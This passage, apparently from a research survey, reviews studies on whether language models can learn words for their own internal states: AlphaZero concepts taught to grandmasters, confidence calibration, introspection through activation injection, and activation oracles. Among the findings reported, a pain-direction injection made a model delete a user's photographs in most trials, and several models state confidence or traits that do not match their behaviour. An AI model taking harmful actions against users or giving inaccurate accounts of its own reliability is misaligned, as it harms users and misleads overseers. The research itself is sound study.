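A pilot study with two models and three concepts tested whether a model could recognize the concept in new answers and compare two answers consistently. Words trained with these recognition and comparison questions passed in 17 of 18 runs. Words trained only through requests of the form "Give me a ~word answer" failed in 11 of 12 tests.

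This matters for self-descriptions, which use words as names, not commands. A soldier can learn to obey "At ease!" without being able to tell whether another soldier is at ease, and models seem to have a similar gap between obeying a word and recognizing what it describes. Africa and Holmes closed this gap for behaviour that is visible in the text. For a word that names an internal state, researchers would need to sort the examples by the state itself, because identical answers can come from different states.

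Most of the concepts in these studies were also familiar to people. Hewitt and colleagues tried one that was not, "more probable according to Gemini than a reference answer". Using their word for it in the prompt worked on 67 per cent of test questions, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt gave five examples instead. People can define this concept but cannot recognize it by reading. They would need to use Gemini to check each time, as Cappelen and Dever's speakers need the red light to find out what is gloobish.

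### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people a chess program's concepts. The program, AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. It has no language, so the researchers had to find its concepts in its activations.

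AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one, and looked for a direction *v* that satisfied

```
v · z⁺  ≥  v · z⁻     at every step
```

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the better and worse continuations. Many directions satisfy such conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to leave only a few entries that matter. They treated each direction as a possible concept and collected other positions where it also favoured AlphaZero's choice.

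To find which of these candidates could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of each concept's positions and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for those directions as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could. Fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates passed both filters. The second filter is an imperfect guide to what people know, since a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in human games.

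Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
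| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The seemingly wasteful detour worked because the advanced pawn exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and come out ahead. A second puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept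 still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

### How much the grandmasters learned

With about four puzzles per concept in each phase, luck could account for many of the individual changes. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if 13 whole-number changes add up to 11, with eight positive and two negative, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The overall improvement is probably real, but it is much less certain than the published error implies.

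It is also unclear what caused the improvement. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, players might simply have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but answer that players at this level look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have tested this better. The researchers made this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from those that belonged to a concept, but not with people.

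Results from Go and from another chess network fit the general picture. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, by breaking away from traditional strategies. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the chess network's early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. This makes Schut and colleagues' decision to look for new concepts in AlphaZero's late layers seem sensible, although the low scores may only mean that deeper layers store human concepts in a form that is harder to read.

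*AI Finds A Way* adds that newer models can explain their moves in English, which should make learning easier. But Schut and colleagues give a reason to prefer puzzles, which is that any description in words will resemble ideas people already have, and a truly new concept may need a new term. They never coined any terms, so their grandmasters had no way to refer to the thirteen concepts.

The word-learning studies mostly taught models new words for old concepts. Someone could combine the two approaches by finding an unfamiliar concept in a language model, teaching it to people through examples, and training the model to use a new word for it. People could then check the model's use of the word against their own. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

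## Self-descriptions that can be given in numbers

As in Lincos, numbers are the easiest place to start. A language model's answers often include a confidence level, such as "I am 80% sure". People can learn something about what the 80 means without looking inside the model, by collecting many answers given with that number and counting how many were right.

### Defining "80% sure"

A speaker is **calibrated** if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, when it says it is 80 per cent confident, it is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80 per cent confidence and gets 62 right. It is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this gap, because a calibrated speaker would get 80 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, and 62 is 4.5 standard deviations below that average.

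A **scoring rule** turns each stated number and its outcome into a penalty. The Brier score, for example, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example it comes to

```
62 right answers:  62 × (0.8 − 1)²  =   2.48
38 wrong answers:  38 × (0.8 − 0)²  =  24.32
Brier score:       (2.48 + 24.32) / 100  =  0.268
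```

If the model had said 62 per cent every time, it would have scored 0.236. Even 50 per cent every time would have given 0.25, so this model would have done better to treat each answer as a coin toss. The Brier score is also what statisticians call proper. If the real chance of being right is *q*, the average penalty for stating *p* is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a speaker who wants a low score has no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Freudenthal's *Mal* tells a character only that an answer was bad. A scoring rule also measures how bad it was, so developers could use one to teach a model what "80% sure" means as well as to test it.

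The definition fixes a relation between stated numbers and outcomes, but it does not settle what a model means by those numbers. The record of 62 right answers fits both an overconfident model that means 80 per cent and a model that uses "80% sure" for what people would call 62 per cent. Other behaviour can help to distinguish the two. A bet that wins one point for a right answer and loses three for a wrong one is worth taking at 80 per cent but not at 62, so a model that gives its confidence as "80%" and declines the bet may mean something weaker by it.

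A model that gave 62 per cent after every answer would be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its numbers wouldn't show which answers to double-check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the numbers distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

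Calibration also does not show that the number describes anything inside the model. A person with a table of the model's past results could write "62%" beside each of its answers and be calibrated without knowing anything about its internal states.

### How models score

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among the four options and always gave 25 per cent as their confidence would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst scored 0.367.

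Some of the questions had answers that the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models tended to answer 25 per cent, which is sensible, but anyone could get that number by counting the options, so it is weak evidence of what goes on inside a model.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used a much harder task. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometry and analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. The researchers excluded those that someone had already solved or that had faulty statements, leaving 87.

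| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 problems, and it solved 9. Solving 9 is remarkable as mathematics, but the forecasts were poorly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.351. A constant forecast of 10 per cent would have scored better, at about 0.09. The forecasts were still of some use for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, though this figure is rough because there were only nine successes and several used related arguments. A mathematician could reasonably use the forecasts to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

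A model's confidence can fail even to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that, on its task, the confidence of five out of six frontier models was either unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. The models differed reliably in their average confidence, so a confidence score was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. The paper also cites a possible reason for overconfidence, which is that training a model to imitate text tends to leave it calibrated, while training it to earn rewards tends to make it overconfident.

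### Where the number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate each answer as it goes along. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested which happens, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They copied the model's activations from the line break just after one answer to the line break just after another. Copying from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the model's stated confidence, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the opposite direction raised stated confidence, and swaps between answers with similar confidence had no comparable effect.

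The line break comes before the request for a rating, so the model had evaluated its answer before it was asked to. The stored evaluation also explained differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words did not. In this model, then, the number it gives depends on an internal state, which makes the report grounded in Lindsey's sense.

That state may not be a good guide to the truth. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that the signal for whether an answer is right and the signal for stated confidence lie along perpendicular directions in a model's activations. A model could therefore contain good information about its likely errors and still state a confidence level that doesn't reflect it. The same paper notes that small chat models report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

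### Weights behind a choice

Preferences offer a second kind of number, which people can check against a model's choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. The options always differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The value of an option was

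*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ... + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the option's score on that attribute. To take an invented case with two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 100 and ceiling height a weight of −50. A flat that scores 0.6 for area and 0.9 for height is worth 60 − 45 = 15. One that scores 0.4 and 0.2 is worth 40 − 10 = 30, so he takes the smaller flat.

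The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each character but never the weights. They then gave the models new choices and statistically inferred the weights that best explained what the models chose. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the stated and inferred weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

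| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| before learning the characters' preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| after learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| after practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the inferred ones, and a correlation of 0.75 means they account for 56 per cent. The best published correlation for people is about 0.80. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or inferred them from their own earlier choices, because the conversations were separate.

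Practice also raised the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71 on characters whose preferences nobody had trained. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about what a character would like could guide both the choices and the reports.

The choices do not fully determine the weights. If all five weights double, Macbeth still prefers the same flats, so a weight of 80 has meaning only relative to the other four. *Dur* and *Sec* had a similar problem, since the receiver could double one if it adjusted the other.

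Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect, because training on the choices might have given them a separate habit of stating the right weights. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a shared cause of the choices and the reports. They repeated the training on the open model Qwen3-32B and saved copies of the model as it trained. An early copy already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between its inferred weights and the intended ones, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. In a later copy the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

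They then trained 32 new characters on top of each copy and estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the patterns for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports often draw on the same stored preferences as choices do. But the two groups' scores overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights for unrelated reasons.

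Models are less accurate when they report preferences that nobody gave them on purpose. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between, for example, two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and other respects, and name the attribute that mattered most. Attribute weights inferred from earlier choices predicted 80.4 per cent of new ones, but the models named the attribute that mattered most according to these weights only 61 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the inferred weights, which mispredicted about a fifth of the choices.

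General dispositions are harder still. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits such as refusing too readily, and had 151 people rate samples of their behaviour. The average correlation between the self-reports and the ratings was 0.09. It was highest, at 0.40, for verbosity, the easiest of these traits to observe. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that earlier studies of this kind collected self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions, which may hide some agreement. Still, these results show that the words have a usable meaning, because researchers must settle what "verbose" means before they can find that a model is wrong about its verbosity.

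### What an outsider could work out

**Privileged access** is a way of knowing one's own states that others do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that people usually know they are hungry without watching themselves eat. A model's report can be accurate without privileged access. One model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But a second model that saw only the request and the sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

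*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) extended this objection to experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. In one, the model read short descriptions of good and bad conduct, and its activations determined the label for each. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In another version, the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

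For Singh and colleagues, a model introspects in the strong sense only if it has privileged access and one of its internal states represents something about another. A rule that printed a warning whenever some internal number passed a threshold would give accurate reports but would not meet the second condition.

They accept that the decision-weight experiments have strong controls against guessing from the question, but note that the reports may reflect stored knowledge rather than observation at the time. In Freudenthal's terms, the model might know its weights without perceiving itself use them. An outsider could also infer the weights by watching enough choices, which is how the researchers checked the reports.

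Researchers usually test for privileged access by training two models on the same record of one model's behaviour and checking whether that model predicts itself better than the other does. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which the model did predict itself better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in a similar comparison between two smaller models.

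The best case for privileged access comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of errors that the explanation removed:

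```
(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the explanation has removed 30 per cent of the errors. Models' own explanations removed 30 to 36 per cent of the errors, depending on the model family. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less. This advantage was small but held in all five families. Between 5 and 15 per cent of self-explanations misled every predictor. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also find an advantage for models trained to describe their own activations.

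Tests on ordinary questions may hide privileged access, because models tend to fail on the same ones. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read another model's activations did about as well as probes that read its own. But the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions that only one of the two models got right, and none in mathematics. This makes sense if any capable model's activations reflect how hard a calculation is, while recall of a particular fact depends on the model. As with any probe, this does not show that the model uses the information when it answers "unsure".

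Lindsey thinks models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, and that this does not show explicit awareness of their own processing. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far. It also points to a difficulty in applying Freudenthal's method, which requires a teacher to use cases that people can check from outside. The easier a report is to check, the more likely it is that an outsider could have made it too, so the self-descriptions whose meaning is easiest to fix are often the ones people least need from the model.

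### Asking a model to rate how it feels

Asking for a number can also change it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) held 100 conversations with each of eight models, which ranged from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and used probes to track wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each reply, they asked the model to rate one of these four states from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it would not affect the rest of the conversation.

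The question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its reading after the user's real next message. The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Even where the two were clearly related, the earlier reading explained an average of only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings. In the corresponding cases after the question, the reading explained 13.6 per cent. Injecting the probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings do depend on something inside the model. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases.

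A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the probe readings just as much, so the cause may be the sudden request for a bare number rather than the mention of feelings. The later reading is also taken at the same computation step that produces the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Neither point makes the rating a good measure of the earlier state. Confidence seems to be different, at least in Gemma, which had already computed the evaluation behind the number before the request.

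Freudenthal's receiver could check what *Sec* 3 meant by measuring the dash beside the number. Similarly, "80% sure" can be checked against outcomes, and decision weights against choices. "Happiness: 7 out of 9" looks just as precise, but it can be checked only against a probe of the model's activations. Martorell and Bianchi built their probe by telling a model to act happy or sad and comparing its activations, and they acknowledge that it may measure expressed emotion and not an underlying state. Nothing outside the model shows what a 7 should be, or whether two models' 7s stand for the same amount of anything.

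Numbers can fix the meaning of words for quantities and dispositions, such as how often a model is right when it says it is sure, or how much it favours one attribute over another. Freudenthal's third chapter also deals partly with dispositions, since *Sci* describes what a character could do if asked. Numbers cannot fix the meaning of words for what a state is like, if it is like anything, or for what the state represents. A model that is 60 per cent sure of a date may have confused two battles or misread the question, and the number is the same in both cases.

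## Attaching words to a model's internal states

Freudenthal taught the word for four by sending four pulses. A researcher cannot display a model's doubt that way, but can produce a chosen internal state by injection, which means adding a direction to the model's activations. The researcher can then see which word the model uses for that state. If the model reliably used the same word for the same state, injection would connect the word to the state much as pointing connects a word to an object.

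The comparison is imperfect. Anyone who can count will get four from four pulses, so the sender and receiver of a Lincos broadcast share the same example. But someone who injects a direction into a network knows how to compute it and how strongly to add it, not what it represents there.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey tried this with 50 randomly chosen words, including "bread" and "secrecy". To get the direction for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about.

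A correct answer is not enough for Lindsey to count the report as introspective. He sets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true of the internal state.
- Grounding: the state causes the description.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's own output. A model that sees it has mentioned bread three times, and concludes that bread is on its mind, has only read its own transcript.
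- Metacognitive representation: the network registers something about the state before it reports it. Suppose an injection just makes the word "love" more likely. Asked what it is thinking about, a model might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" without having registered anything about itself.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Injecting a direction for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but it gives the model no obvious reason to answer "yes". He therefore counts a trial as a success only if the model reports detecting something before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he has not found the representation itself.

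Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". In one of the odd failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

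Another of Lindsey's experiments examines how a model reports whether it meant to say something. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had said it, and when asked, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" direction into the activations before that point, the model said it had intended the word. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's account of its intention depended partly on its earlier internal state.

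The naming results are harder to interpret. Lindsey made the "bread" direction from the word "bread", so a model that names it correctly returns the word he started with. He also injected random directions and reversed ones, which are the injections most like a concept people lack. Opus 4.1 sometimes detected these too, although random directions had to be much stronger, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. It gave them names such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Nobody could mark these names right or wrong, because nobody knows what the reverse of "bread" represents.

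### Detecting a change and naming it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of usable trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs, but neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

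Most of Qwen's wrong names (3,542 of 4,733) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. If a model had partial access to what the researchers had injected, its mistakes should instead include near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald also changed naming without changing detection much. When they made it look as if the model had already said the concept's name, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection stayed about the same, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong names also appeared earlier in answers than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. The right word appears when the continuing injection pushes the model towards it.

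In Freudenthal's scene about perceiving, Hb reproduces a noise to prove that he perceived it. If Hb behaved like Qwen, he would often know that something had happened but reproduce the wrong noise, and it would usually be the same wrong noise each time.

Some of the "yes" answers may come from a general bias towards saying yes. At one setting, Qwen said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald relied on, it reported injections more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias does not explain the whole effect.

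*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to two sets of features, patterns that a separately trained tool picks out of the network's activity. One set normally pushes the answer towards "no". An injection activates many earlier features that suppress this set, which allows the model to answer "yes". Restoring the strongest "no" features to their normal values cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The researchers tested naming by having the model complete a sentence about the thought. Naming depends mostly on later layers, and the same change cut it only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

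Before its training as an assistant, Gemma answered "yes" about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was an injection. In another model, whose training stages are public, injections changed how often it answered "yes" only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on human text had therefore taught these models the words "I detect something" without connecting them to an internal change. Later training made the connection, although nobody had designed it to.

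Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models to locate a change instead of naming it. They marked ten positions in a text, injected a concept at one of them or nowhere, and had the model answer with a position or "none". Three small models chose the right position 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. A correct position is better evidence of introspection than a correct name, because a push towards "bread" cannot explain the answer "6". When the injection was a random direction of the same size, the models scored below chance. The figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

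In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues removed the injection before asking the model about it. By default, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent after an injection. When the prompt included a document on how earlier activations could influence a later answer, the probability rose to 39.9 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent without an injection. With the most favourable prompt, the model could also identify some injected concepts from a list of nine, choosing "programming" correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and "truth" 86 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection might make a word more probable without the model recognizing anything about its own state.

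It is also unclear what a model means by "injected". When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights, its answers were about as accurate as when they correctly described the injection. In Lindsey's design, "my activations have been altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated these claims by adding trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish injection from the effect of the prompt. For these models, "I detect an injected thought" is closer in meaning to "something is unusual" than to "my activations have been altered".

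### Pain, sadness and fear

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, published in November 2026, Ferrara used directions for pain, sadness and fear. These are closer to the states people want models to report than an injected thought about bread is. The pain direction came from Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg, who had found that it led models to choose harmful actions.

Ferrara injected a direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. He then asked, in a new turn, whether anything had changed. The model could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. He compared the reports with three controls:

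- Sham runs had no injection, and measured how often the model reported a feeling anyway.
- Matched random directions changed the model's next-word probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within 3 per cent. A model that responded only to being disturbed would respond to these as well.
- In text-only runs, the model saw the answer it had written under injection, but Ferrara removed the injection from its activations. Any emotion it then reported had to come from reading its own words.

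The main runs used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and a version of Qwen with an adapter (a small set of added weights) that removes its trained tendency to deny having feelings. Each model did 120 tasks with three wordings of the question and four injection strengths. Together they produced 52,920 reports.

For each of the 108 combinations of model, wording, emotion and strength, Ferrara compared 120 pairs of reports, one with the state present and one from the text alone. In 106 combinations, there were no pairs in which only the report with the state present named the right emotion. A small effect could still exist, but if it occurred in 2.5 per cent of pairs, the chance of seeing none in 120 would be 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5 per cent, so Ferrara puts any effect below 2.5 percentage points. The other two combinations had one such pair each, which raises the limit for those two to 3.9 points. Qwen2.5-32B,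 with and without its own adapter, named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials.

The question may have come too late, since the injection had stopped by then, so Ferrara also tried keeping the injection on throughout the question and the answer. At about the strength used in the original work, models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of reports about itself, but it also attributed pain to 38.3 per cent of neutral passages that Ferrara presented as someone else's writing. The injection made the word more likely whatever the subject, so its use in a self-description meant very little.

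The state was still present in the activations just before the report, where a probe could separate pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, against 58 to 77 per cent in the text-only runs. The state also affected Qwen2.5-32B's behaviour, although the model's reports gave no information about it. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80.2 per cent of trials under the pain direction, 29.2 per cent under sadness and none in sham runs.

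### Learning one word and then the next

Ferrara then showed that training can attach a word to an internal state. He trained an adapter to name the states, keeping the text identical in every condition so that only the activations could provide the right label. After training on 80 tasks, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models named the state correctly on all 40 new tasks, including when Ferrara asked "how do you feel right now", a wording he had not used in training.

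To find out whether the models had learned a general way to put states into words, Ferrara trained the adapter on pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and one random direction, then tested it on new states. The options included all the correct answers.

| New state | Usual answer from Qwen | Usual answer from Llama |
|---|---|---|
| sadness | pain (every trial) | pain (80%) |
| anger | fear (70%) | fear (49%) or nothing |
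| calm | nothing | nothing |
| music | joy | nothing |

Both models still named the trained states correctly every time. Llama never named a new state, and Qwen named each one in at most 6 per cent of trials.

Lincos relies on early words to help teach later ones. For example, a receiver learns *Ani*, "perceive", by seeing that it differs from *Sci*, "know". The models here didn't get this kind of help. Learning labels for "pain" and "fear" didn't help them label sadness, even though they already had the English word "sadness".

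Ferrara is cautious about this result because training never rewarded the labels for the new states and so may have taught the models to avoid them. When he used the first-person wording that the models had not been trained on, Qwen named anger in 51 per cent of trials, which suggests that this avoidance was part of the problem.

A larger set of training examples may also help. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained one extra vector on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the new concept rose by about 55 percentage points, with no false alarms. But the paper made each direction from the concept's own word, as Lindsey did. A model could therefore succeed by learning to say whatever word the injection made more likely, which would not help with a state that no existing word describes.

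### Whose word is "pain"?

Researchers made the pain direction by contrasting sentences about pain with matched sentences about fear, sadness and other experiences. They also removed the main ways the comparison sentences differed from one another. The label "pain" came from the people who sorted the sentences. The direction represents whatever separates human descriptions of pain from the others, and calling it "pain" assumes that this difference, when it occurs in the model, is pain.

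Some of Ferrara's results don't fit the label very well. When Llama completed prompts ending in "I feel:" under the pain direction at its original strength, 9 of 10 completions included words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless". In 5 of those 9, the words came from lists of options that the model had written itself, so those completions are weak evidence of what the state is. Still, none of the 160 completions in this test, under any direction, mentioned physical pain.

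The direction might instead represent the topic of pain, no matter who is suffering. Ferrara built a second direction from sentences about other people's pain and compared the two by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine was between 0.63 and 0.73, so the two directions have much in common. But sentences about the speaker's own pain moved the activations about twice as far along the original direction as sentences about other people's pain did, so the topic alone doesn't explain the results. The labels "self-reproach" and "someone is being hurt" also each fit some of the evidence.

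A model that accurately described its state as self-reproach would therefore have been marked wrong. This can't explain most of the failures to report pain, because the models usually said that nothing had changed, and they did no better when Ferrara let them answer in their own words. The problem matters more for the trained adapter, whose perfect score shows that the model learned to give the researchers' label. Training could presumably have attached "joy" or a nonsense word to the same direction just as well, so the score is no evidence that "pain" was the right word.

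### Training a translator

Instead of asking a model about itself, researchers can train another copy of it to translate its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies that accept activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them in English. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add an activation *v* from the original model to the oracle's own activation *h* at each one:

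```
h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖
```

The double bars stand for length, so the added part always has the same length as *h*.

Researchers train the oracle on about a million questions whose answers they already know, such as whether a film review was positive or what words came next in a text. This creates a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, so its answers would contain nothing people could not learn by reading the text.

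The better tests use facts that are not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave each oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles for three open models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent. In another test, a model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. These results show that an oracle can extract hidden information, but it is often wrong and usually answers even when it has little evidence.

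Natural language autoencoders need no answer key for their main training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Their score is

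```
1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)
```

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score does not depend on what the words mean, so the reconstructions would be just as good if both copies swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" throughout. The words keep roughly their English meanings because the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalize the describer for drifting from that style. The human vocabulary therefore comes in at the start, as it does with the pain direction.

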